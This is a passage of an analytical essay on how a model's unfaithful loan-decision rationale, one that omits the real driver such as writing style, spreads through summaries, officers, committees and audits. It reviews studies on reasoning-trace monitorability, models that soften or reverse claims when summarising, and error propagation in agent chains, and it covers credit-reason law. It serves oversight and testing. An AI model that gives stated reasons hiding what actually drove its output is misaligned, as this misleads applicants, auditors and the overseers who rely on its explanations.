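Groups of people can also defer to AI more than individuals do. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used. Ninety-three worked alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three that had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

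| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct predictions | 63% | 76% |
| Followed wrong predictions | 53% | 68% |
| Decisions that were correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS significantly more often, whether it was right or wrong, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The tool was right on only 57 percent of the cases, so following it more often could hardly improve the results.

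The extra reliance may be partly due to how groups used the tool's prediction in discussion. In the chat logs, groups often opened with the prediction, and members cited it to support their own views. Some also used it to settle disagreements, with one participant saying, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine".

A rough calculation suggests that such tiebreaking could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals, without any member finding the tool more convincing. Suppose each member independently favours a wrong prediction 53 percent of the time, as individuals did. A group of three deciding by majority would follow it 54 percent of the time, and a pair that settles every disagreement in the tool's favour would follow it 78 percent of the time. Given the number of pairs and threes in the experiment, groups would follow 65 percent of wrong predictions and,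 by the same reasoning, 77 percent of correct ones. Both figures are close to what Chiang and colleagues observed, although the logs don't show how often tiebreaking happened.

Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, while the gap was under 2 points for groups. Group members were also more confident when they correctly overruled the tool. In an exploratory analysis, groups whose members judged cases in different ways relied on the tool less but were no more accurate.

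Chiang and colleagues also asked participants how much each feature of a defendant influenced the tool's predictions. The correlation between these ratings and the features' actual association with the predictions was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had almost no idea what the predictions depended on, and discussion didn't noticeably help. They had seen only the predictions, without rationales, so they had little evidence of which features mattered.

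Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, gave groups explanations of a whole system rather than of individual recommendations. Eight focus groups and twelve individuals considered whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. The explanations helped groups reach a shared understanding and find arguments on both sides. Individuals studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the study's tasks, but had nobody to debate with. This was a small interview study, and it provides little evidence about how a committee would handle a series of recommendations.

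No published experiment seems to have tested committees with rationales known to be unfaithful. A committee could be harder to mislead than a single reader, or easier. Five readers have more chances than one to notice a missing fact such as the applicant's savings, and one objection may be enough to start a proper discussion. But a rationale also gives members a ready argument for the recommendation. In Chiang and colleagues' chatroom, a member who wanted the tool's support had to mention the tool. With a rationale, the same member could say that the applicant's debt was too high, and the others might take this as a colleague's own judgement.

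## What survives several handoffs

At the invented bank, a summarising model, a loan officer and a committee all handle a file after the first model has written its rationale. Each could notice a driver missing from that rationale, but how likely they are to do so depends on what they receive. If they receive only text that holds no trace of the driver, even a careful reader can't find it there.

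### The limit on text alone

Suppose the bank rejects two applicants who both have a debt ratio of 44 percent. The ratio drove one rejection and the informal writing drove the other, but the model wrote the same thing about both, that the ratio exceeds the limit. Let *D* be 1 if the writing drove a rejection and 0 if it didn't, and let *T* be the text that the model passes on. Suppose also that every possible text *t* is equally likely in both cases:

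$$P(T = t \mid D = 1) = P(T = t \mid D = 0).$$

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing evidence, then yields

$$P(D = 1 \mid T = t) = \frac{P(T = t \mid D = 1)\,P(D = 1)}{P(T = t)} = P(D = 1).$$

If the writing drives 5 percent of rejections, a reader who has studied the rationale for a rejection should still put the chance that the writing drove it at 5 percent. In the notation of information theory, *I*(*D*; *T*) = 0, where *D* is what drove the rejection and *T* is the text of the rationale.

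Now a second model rewrites *T* as a summary *S*. It works only from *T*, so once *T* is known, *S* adds nothing about *D*, and *I*(*D*; *S* | *T*) = 0. The information that *T* and *S* jointly carry about *D* can be split in two ways:

$$I(D;T) + I(D;S \mid T) = I(D;S) + I(D;T \mid S).$$

The second term is zero and the last can't be negative, so

$$I(D;S) \le I(D;T).$$

By the *data processing inequality*, a rewrite can preserve or lose information about what drove the model's output, but it can't add any. If the first text carries none, neither does the summary, the summary of the summary, or the letter to the applicant, even if a stronger model writes them.

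David Blackwell proved a related result in 1953. According to *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), it shows that a decision-maker who uses evidence rationally never does better with a garbled version of a signal than with the original, whatever the decision.

The condition that each text is equally likely with and without the driver requires more than leaving the driver out of the rationale. A rationale might never mention the writing but still sound harsher when the writing drove the decision. If rationales sometimes mention the driver, a rationale that doesn't is also weak evidence that the driver was absent. Suppose the writing drives 50 of 1,000 decisions, and the rationale mentions this in 10 of those 50 and in none of the other 950. After reading a rationale that doesn't mention the writing, an officer should lower the chance that the writing drove the decision from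 5 percent to 40 / 990, or about 4 percent.

A reader can also fail to use information that a reasoning trace contains. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that a trace can help an ideal reader predict a property of the output only if it carries information about that property beyond what the prompt contains. Real readers can do worse than the ideal reader because they misjudge how the reasoning leads to the output or don't recognise the property when they see it.

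### Ways around the limit

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the inequality applies only along a Markov chain, where each step depends on earlier ones only through the step just before it. A later stage can exceed the limit if it gets information that didn't pass through the text.

The simplest source is the original file. An officer who opens the application will see the lower case and the exclamation marks, but still won't know whether they affected the recommendation, because the file doesn't show what the model would have recommended for a formal statement.

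A paired-input test does reveal the role, because it reruns the model on a formal version of the statement.

The bank can also compare many decisions. If informal writers get fewer approvals than formal writers with similar finances, the writing probably matters, even if no single rationale shows it. Small effects take thousands of files to establish, as they did for Arcuschin and colleagues. The comparison also requires a record of each applicant's writing alongside the decision, so a bank can't make it if it archives only the one-page summaries.

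Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also examine those. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a monitor that doesn't know the model's weights can sometimes learn more from the activations than from the transcript. The big commercial providers don't give their customers access to activations.

### What fades and what persists

No published experiment seems to have followed a factor through a whole pipeline after a model relied on it and, without being told to, left it out of its explanation. The closest is *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026), in which three commercial models took turns judging whether 32 Taiwanese officials should be removed from office in the 2025 recall votes. Every model had the same background articles and official posts. Each passed on a stance between −1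 and +1, a confidence rating and a reason. In some runs, the first model also saw ten social media comments, mostly in favour of recall.

The first model's stance moved 0.171 towards recall compared with matched runs without comments. The second and third models had not seen the comments, but their stances still moved by 0.105 and 0.078, so almost half the influence survived two handoffs. Only 4.9 percent of the first model's reasons restated a claim from the comments, and its stance still moved by 0.147 in the other cases.

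The comments did make the reasons more negative in tone, but Hsu and colleagues found this by comparing matched runs. Someone reading a single reason would have had nothing to compare it with.

Most of the influence came from the written reason. When later models received only the stance and confidence, their average drift from what each concluded alone fell from 0.097 to 0.021. When they received the reason without the numbers, it was 0.067. A reason can still state a conclusion in words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the conclusion.

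The influence faded partly because every model had the official evidence. When a model received a stance that differed from its own reading of that evidence, it changed the stance 42 percent of the time and, on average, moved it about a quarter of the way back to its own view. When all three models saw the comments, more of the shift remained. Access to the original file may therefore not protect the bank if the summarising model reacts to informal writing the same way the first model does. The study covers one political dispute with no correct answer, so it measures influence rather than error.

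Handoffs can also lose a driver that the first model did mention. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise workplace conversations that contained both facts and remarks about them, such as "for the scheduler only" or "not confirmed". They scored how well the remarks survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). Ordinary summaries scored about 0.80 and summaries of at most 25 words about 0.57, while the facts survived almost intact at either length. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) likewise found that handoffs can weaken an established judgement while still mentioning its subject. If the bank's first model had added that the informal tone may have counted against the applicant, a short summary might well keep the ratio and drop the remark, though neither study tested remarks of that kind.

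Summarising summaries does more damage than summarising once. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. By the end, the chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

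Liu then varied what the agents could see. Changing agents caused no loss if each new agent received the complete record. When new agents still received only a note, but the note's writer could consult all the earlier rounds, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured ledger helped little. The notes mainly lacked rules that took several rounds to work out. The effect of writing style on loan decisions is similar because it shows up over many files, so a summary of one file can't capture it.

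Models also sometimes change what they relay. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim. One claim agreed with what the models had learned in training and the other conflicted with it. Models were 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points less likely to report the conflicting claim as written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap.

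Some summaries stated the opposite of the source without warning. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, did this in 46.9 percent of cases on safety-related topics, up from 6.2 percent before it was trained on preferences between responses. When the sources were real health posts, which made their claims less forcefully, models mostly softened the claims and almost never reversed them. Instructing models to report the source faithfully helped most of them but made 5 of 15 worse.

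Zahraei and colleagues tested a single relay, using documents that made claims about the world rather than about a model's reasons. But a rationale that openly cited an applicant's religion as a reason for rejection would also conflict with what models learn in training. A summarising model might soften or remove the admission, leaving the next reader with a more acceptable reason.

### Planted errors in a financial pipeline

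In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how well checkers could find false numbers at each stage of a pipeline. Four agents answered 140 questions about company filings. A researcher, the only agent with the filings, extracted figures. An analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a narrative, and a reviewer checked the narrative for consistency.

After the researcher finished, a program altered 346 numbers, changing amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the altered figure to calculate an 8.3 percent rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply chains, and the reviewer approves the report.

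Two checkers then examined each stage's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without sources, while a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output of | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected | Errors either detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

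Most of the decline came before the review. A wrong figure is easiest to spot in its original form, before it becomes a growth rate or part of a story. Some errors may also have disappeared because the writer left out the wrong figure, in which case a checker can't find it and it does no harm. In a second experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, only 60.7 percent of the planted errors reached the final report when nobody checked anything. The 23.7 percent that neither checker found at the end of the first experiment may therefore include some that were no longer there.

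The second experiment compared three arrangements:

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score for consistency (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their experiment doesn't isolate timing. After a check at a handoff, the next agent received a note with the correction. The check at the end could flag an error, but no agent came after it to fix anything, so it couldn't reduce the number of surviving errors. The 2.3-point difference between the final check and no check is probably due to chance. A fairer comparison would let the final check correct the report or send it back to the writer.

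Early checks may still be better, since the first one alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors. But all the checks had the correct numbers to compare against. The bank could check a debt ratio this way, but not an opinion about whether an applicant is reliable.

The paper also offers a formula for longer pipelines, which multiplies the shares of errors that escape each check:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

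This predicts that 10.6 percent of errors pass all three checks, but 23.1 percent did. At least one check caught the other 76.9 percent. Singh and Pawar compare their prediction with the 16.2 percent of errors that remained in the final report, but that figure also depends on what the agents did with the errors after the checks.

The formula fails because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught. Let *M*<sub>k</sub> mean that check *k* misses an error. The correct product is

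$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2),$$

in which each later rate covers only the errors that earlier checks missed. About 85 of the 346 errors got past the first check. The formula implies that the other two checks would catch 48 of these, but they caught about 5.

The escape rate of 89.3 percent at the third check is also misleading. The earlier checks had already removed most of the errors, and only 24.6 percent were still present at the writer's stage, so few were left for the third check to catch. Singh and Pawar take the rate as evidence that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative, but in the first experiment, where nobody had corrected anything, the program still detected 65.0 percent of the errors in the writer's output.

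### Why a missing driver is harder to find

A program can catch a false number by comparing it with the source. But at the bank, the same program would find 44 percent in both the rationale and the application, so it would pass the file at every handoff.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges detect missing facts as well as they detect added or altered ones. The test used 500 pairs of clinical notes, in which one note was sound and the other had a single flaw of one of these kinds. The judges read each note along with a transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, they scored the flawed note below the sound one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with a missing fact, where 50 percent is chance.

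*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models often fail to identify what has been deleted from a text, even when they can compare it with the original. People may do better in some settings. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions in clinical notes about as often as other planted errors.

Rewording the instructions or letting several judges vote didn't solve the problem. The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9 percent of notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of sound ones.

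This approach would be hard to use for the factors that drove a recommendation. A checker could list everything in a loan application, including the tone of the personal statement, but a good rationale leaves out most of those features, so a checker that flagged every missing feature would flag every file. The tone belongs in the rationale only if it changed the recommendation, and the checker can't determine that from the application.

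### Predicting how errors spread

Since multiplying escape rates is unreliable, other researchers have built models of how each agent responds to errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run the same task with and without an error in the input. A judge model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The researchers then estimate two matrices for each agent *v*. *A*<sub>v</sub> describes how differences in the incoming messages change the agent's input, and *M*<sub>v</sub> describes how differences in the input change its output. For a chain of three agents, the predicted difference in the final output is

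$$\hat{y} = M_3 A_3\, M_2 A_2\, M_1 A_1\, z,$$

where *z* is the difference at the start. With only one type of error, each agent is reduced to a single number. If the three agents pass on 80, 50 and 50 percent of a difference, 20 percent of it reaches the end.

In tests with six workflows, the method ranked situations by how strongly the final output would react, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual ones. A regression directly from the initial error to the final output achieved 0.47. The method was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the reaction, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A bank could use such a method to find out which of two pipelines is more fragile, but not to estimate how many errors will get through.

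The same experiments show that a false fact does more damage when it reaches agents through a shared source. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the false fact, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. A summary that goes to a whole committee is more like the first case.

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the chance that an agent's answer is wrong. Their model allows for agents that correct mistakes as well as agents that repeat them. For an agent that receives one message, the estimated risk is

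$$\hat{r} = \sigma\bigl(b + (1 - r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1\bigr),$$

where *σ* converts a score into a probability, *b* reflects the agent's own uncertainty, and *r* is the estimated chance that the sender was wrong. The effect of the exchange is *δ*<sub>0</sub> if the sender was right and *δ*<sub>1</sub> if the sender was wrong. Take *b* = −1, *δ*<sub>0</sub> = −1 and *δ*<sub>1</sub> = 2. The receiver's risk is then 25 percent if the sender had a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and 60 percent if that chance was 80 percent. If the receiver had spotted and corrected the sender's mistake, *δ*<sub>1</sub> could be negative.

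In chains of four small Qwen models, carrying the risk estimates along the whole chain modestly raised the probability of ranking a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one, from 0.631 to 0.655, where 0.5 is chance. The method also needs the receiver's response, so it can't prevent an error.

Neither method would reveal the problem at the hypothetical bank, where the rejection is right and the rationale is true. Yu and colleagues track false or irrelevant content, and Ganguly and colleagues track wrong answers.

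### A thousand loan files

A rough calculation shows what several reviewers might achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank processes 1,000 files, that the writing style decides 50 of them, and that the model mentions the style in 10 of those 50 rationales and omits it from the other 40. Suppose also that each reviewer flags rationales at the same rates as Park and colleagues' readers, who flagged deleted steps 39.4 percent of the time and sound reasoning 15.5 percent of the time.

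One reviewer would flag about 16 of the 40 silent rationales and pass the other 24. If a second reviewer judged independently, about 15 (40 × 0.606²) would pass both. If the second reviewer missed the same cases as the first, all 24 would still pass. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, about 19 would pass both. Committee members who have read the same summary are unlikely to judge fully independently.

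The reviewer would also flag about 147, or 15.5 percent, of the 950 files in which the style played no part. Of the 163 flags in total, only 16 would be right, about one in ten. The table adds some other assumptions and leaves out the 10 rationales that name the driver.

| Reviewers | Silent rationales that pass | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | 147 | 10% |
| Two, independent, either can flag a file | 15 | 272 | 9% |
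| Two, independent, both must flag a file | 34 | 23 | 21% |
| One, with Park and colleagues' rates for right verdicts | 28 | 38 | 25% |
| One, if the text holds no trace of the driver | 34 | 147 | 4% |

A second independent reviewer who can also flag files catches about 10 more silent rationales but adds about 124 false alarms. An officer who finds nothing wrong in nine out of ten flagged files may soon stop taking flags seriously. If both reviewers must agree to flag a file, the flags become more reliable, but most silent rationales go unflagged.

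The borrowed detection rate is for deleted steps, and hidden drivers are probably harder to notice. The last row therefore assumes that rationales read the same with and without the driver, so a reviewer who sees only the text flags both kinds at the same rate, here 15.5 percent. About 6 of the 40 silent rationales get a flag, and 4 percent of all flags are right, which is no better than if the bank picked files at random.

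A rerun doesn't depend on what the rationale contains. Suppose the bank reran all 1,000 files with the writing style changed, and the recommendation flipped in all 50 cases where style had determined the outcome. If 1 to 5 percent of the other recommendations also flipped by chance, as Chua and Evans found with exam questions, there would be about 10 to 48 false alarms. Between half and five-sixths of the flips would be real effects of style, even before the bank repeated any runs.

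## When the adopted reason becomes the official reason

Once the loan officer at the hypothetical bank signs, the model's sentence about debt becomes the bank's official reason and goes into the case note under the officer's name. The letter to the applicant, any appeal and the next audit all start from that note.

### From the case note to the audit

Someone who opens the file a year later will see the note but probably not the model's output, and can't tell whether the officer worked out the reason or copied it. If the bank trains new officers on old files, they will learn that debt explains these rejections.

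The applicant acts on the letter, which can cost her a lot of money without improving her chances. If she earns $5,000 a month, lowering her debt payments from 44 percent of her income to 31 percent means cutting them by $650 a month, perhaps by spending her savings. At 31 percent, an officer may notice that another rejection would break the bank's rule. If she stops at 38 percent, where officers may use their judgement, the officer has no rule to check the recommendation against, and the second letter can give her debt as the reason again.

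An appeal panel reviews the reason recorded in the file. For the first rejection, it finds a ratio of 44 percent and a limit of 40, and upholds the decision. The applicant can't object to the role her writing played because it doesn't appear in any document. If the panel runs the same file through the model again, it will probably get the same recommendation, which may look like confirmation.

Even a successful appeal may achieve little. Suppose the applicant at 38 percent proves that a late payment cited against her was the bank's mistake. The panel strikes out that reason and sends the file back for a new assessment. The model reads the same personal statement and recommends rejection again, this time citing her recent change of job.

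Auditors who check recorded reasons against the facts will find that the debt figures are right, but they will get the wrong totals if they count the reasons. In the earlier calculation, writing style decided 50 of 1,000 files but appeared in the rationales for only 10, so a count would put its influence at 1 percent of decisions instead of 5 percent. The error is more serious if the unrecorded factor is illegal to use. Arcuschin and colleagues found that religion shifted one model's loan decisions. American lenders may not discriminate by religion, but an investigator would see no sign of a violation in a file that mentions only debt.

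### Whose decision the reason explains

The bank could reply that its letter doesn't have to describe the model, because the officer made the decision and the officer's reason was debt. Whether that is true depends on what the officer would have done with other files.

| Application | Model's recommendation | Officer who applies the 40 percent limit | Officer who follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
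| 44 percent, informal | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 44 percent, formal | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| 31 percent, informal | Reject | Approve | Reject |

When the officer who applies the limit decides the case, the letter is accurate even though the model's rationale was unfaithful, because the ratio determines the bank's decision and the applicant's writing has no effect. The letter is false when the officer who follows the model decides, because the decision then depends on the writing. Both officers would write the same note about the applicant who wrote informally and had a ratio of 44 percent, so nobody can tell from that file whether the letter is true.

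A legal duty to give accurate reasons therefore raises two questions. Must the bank disclose the factor that decided the case, or only give an explanation the applicant can understand? Does an officer's signature change what the bank must disclose?

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, entitle people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a creditor must disclose the principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a clear and sensible reason isn't enough if it is the wrong one.

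The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. But when a lender uses a credit scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the CFPB's example of "age of automobile". By that standard, if writing style were a principal factor in a score, the bank would have to write "style of personal statement". This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, at least of the main factors, even if the explanation is a poor one.

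With a traditional scorecard, the lender can calculate the reasons. One method that the bureau accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. If an applicant has 15 points for debt, where the average is 40, and 20 points for time in the current job, where the average is 30, the lender lists debt first in the notice because its gap is 25 points rather than 10.

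A language model that reads a personal statement has no list of points to subtract, but it supplies a rationale. Because the rationale is already in the right form for a notice, a lender may be tempted to copy it without checking that it names the factors the model used.

The duty also changes when a person decides. For what the bureau calls a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". Both officers in the table reviewed the debt ratio, so the bank could argue that its letter meets this rule in either case, even the one where the writing decided the outcome. An applicant's lawyer could answer that the ratio wasn't a principal reason if the officer would have approved someone with the same debt who wrote formally.

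Many lenders combine a score with a person's assessment. If the applicant fails at one stage, the reasons given must come from that stage. If the score is borderline and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. The commentary doesn't mention language models, so it is unclear which rule applies when a model recommends a decision and an officer confirms it. If the model counts as one of two components, the bank must still disclose the reasons for the model's recommendation, even though an officer signed the decision.

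In 2022 the bureau issued a circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, under the circular a creditor couldn't excuse a failure to comply by arguing that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with another on the proper use of sample forms for refusal notices. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew that day, and explains how consumers' lawyers can still use them in court.

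The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the duty applies to algorithms, but not the duty itself. The official interpretation was still on the bureau's website in August 2026, including its accuracy requirement. A lender that doesn't know which factors its model used will still have difficulty describing them accurately.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Organisations have a reason to add a human signature, because a real human decision falls outside Article 22.

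In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that the banks using its scores made the loan decisions. Because SCHUFA was a separate company, the ruling doesn't settle whether a decision is automated when a bank's own officer follows the bank's own model. The same reasoning seems to apply, though, if the officer nearly always agrees with the model, because the model then in effect determines the outcome.

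A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the person must be told. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, reports that a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the agency must do in practice.

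In this real case, a company relied on an automated assessment to refuse a customer, and the stated ground didn't fit what she knew about her own credit. The available accounts don't establish what drove the assessment, so the case doesn't prove that the agency gave an unfaithful explanation. Much like the bank's committee, the phone operator had a result from an earlier stage and apparently little information about how that stage had reached it.

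The Court held that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Because of the word "actually", a plausible account of how such a system might work wouldn't be enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible.

How much the explanation must disclose is less certain. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports that the person must be able to understand which of their data the automated decision used. The hypothetical bank could truthfully list income, debts, payment history and the personal statement, and the applicant still wouldn't know that the statement was decisive. The judges also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is more useful. That would reveal the influence of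 the statement's writing, provided the bank tested a change in it.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025 as part of a package of digital laws. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, reports that lawmakers passed the part on AI separately and that the rest of the package was not yet law.

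### Explanations and oversight under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider than Article 22 in one important respect. It gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision about them, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a legal study for Austria's consumer ministry, concludes that the right applies even when a person makes the whole decision, as long as the system's output played more than a minor part.

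Some lawyers dispute that reading because Recital 171, an introductory passage of the Act, describes decisions "based mainly" on the output. They would exclude decisions that a system only helped to prepare. Hospes and colleagues reply that the article itself doesn't contain the word "mainly" and that a recital can't override the article. In their view, the right still applies when an officer signs the decision.

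The organisation has to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. According to Hospes and colleagues, the explanation of the system's role includes the stage at which it was used, how much of the decision it determined, and whether a person could change the result and did so in this case. The applicant would learn more from this than from the bank's letter, including that a model had recommended rejection and that the officer had changed nothing.

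The "main elements" matter more for the driver, but the Act doesn't define them. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", which concerns how well people can understand it. The argument for also requiring accuracy comes from the explanation's purpose, which Recital 171 describes as giving people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who challenges the debt ratio when her writing decided the case has no such basis. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation, also insists that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A court would probably reject an explanation that the bank knew to be false, but how it would treat a bank that passed on its model's rationale in good faith is harder to predict.

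It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that all remaining provisions of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, unless the amending law had postponed them. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), didn't postpone Article 86, so on paper the article already applies. But the law did move most of the rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027.

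But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among them, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the later date, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption could mean that a private bank that installed its model in 2026 owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until it significantly redesigns the model after December 2027. A court might prefer a reading that gives the article some effect in the meantime.

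Article 14, on human oversight, is clearly among the postponed rules. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that a warning won't be enough. Article 26(2) makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training and authority, as the compliance software company Holistic AI points out.

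Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for credit decisions, so the bank's committee could rely on the officer's summary. The article also doesn't require a system's stated reasons to be true. Interpreting an output correctly might include knowing what produced it, but the text refers only to the interpretation tools "available". A vendor could supply the invented bank with a fluent rationale, a warning about overreliance and a button to reject the recommendation. The officer could then overrule the model on the file at 44 percent, but would have no reason to do so.

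## How to test a pipeline and limit the spread

A bank that must give accurate reasons for its decisions needs to know what changes them, and it can't learn that from the reasons on file. It can find out by running a paired-input test on the whole process instead of only on the model. No published study seems to have tested models and people together this way, so the procedure below combines methods that researchers have used on single stages.

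### Testing every stage

At the invented bank, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a feature that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the writing style of the personal statement.
2. Copy a sample of old applications and rewrite each statement in the opposite style. Check that the rewrite keeps every fact, because a version that loses "six years in the same job" tests job history as well as style.
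3. Put both versions through every stage, from the assessing model to the committee.
4. At each handoff, record the decision, the stated reasons, and whether those reasons mention style as an influence.

An officer who saw both versions of a file would recognise the test, so the two versions go to different officers, mixed in with ordinary work. Testers can then use the results to distinguish three faults.

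| Fault | Style changes the recommendation | Rationale mentions style | Summary mentions style | Style changes the officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model omitted the driver | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The summary dropped it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The officer saw it and followed the model anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two officers can disagree about a file for many reasons, so the values in the last column must be averages over many pairs. If style changes the recommendation but not the officers' decisions, the officers are probably applying the debt limit themselves, which would make the letters that cite debt true. If style changes only the officers' decisions, it affects them independently of the recommendation.

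Suppose style changes the recommendation in 60 of 1,000 pairs. The model's rationale mentions style in 12 of those 60, the summary mentions it in 5, and the officer objects in 2. Of the 58 cases without an objection, the model omitted style in 48, the summary dropped it in 7, and the officer saw it but didn't object in 3. A better summariser could therefore help in at most 7 cases.

The bank can go further by changing one text and keeping everything else the same. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) did this with recorded runs of AI agents that had failed at a task. It repaired one error, kept the agent's tool results unchanged, let the agent continue, and checked whether a later error disappeared. The bank could add a sentence about style to the 48 silent rationales and see whether officers decide differently. If they don't, a more candid model won't change the bank's decisions.

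Reading the logs is a poor substitute for such reruns. Hou and colleagues also asked models to find the errors in failed runs. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.6 out of 100 for identifying both the type and location of an error, and 9.5 when it had a map of which errors tend to cause which. If a model correctly rejected something but left out a factor that drove the decision, that omission would be even harder to find, because the log contains no failure to explain.

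### How many files and how many runs

Let *f* be the share of pairs in which the decision differs between the two versions, and *d* the net difference in approval rates. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, McNemar's test needs about

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,f}{d^2}$$

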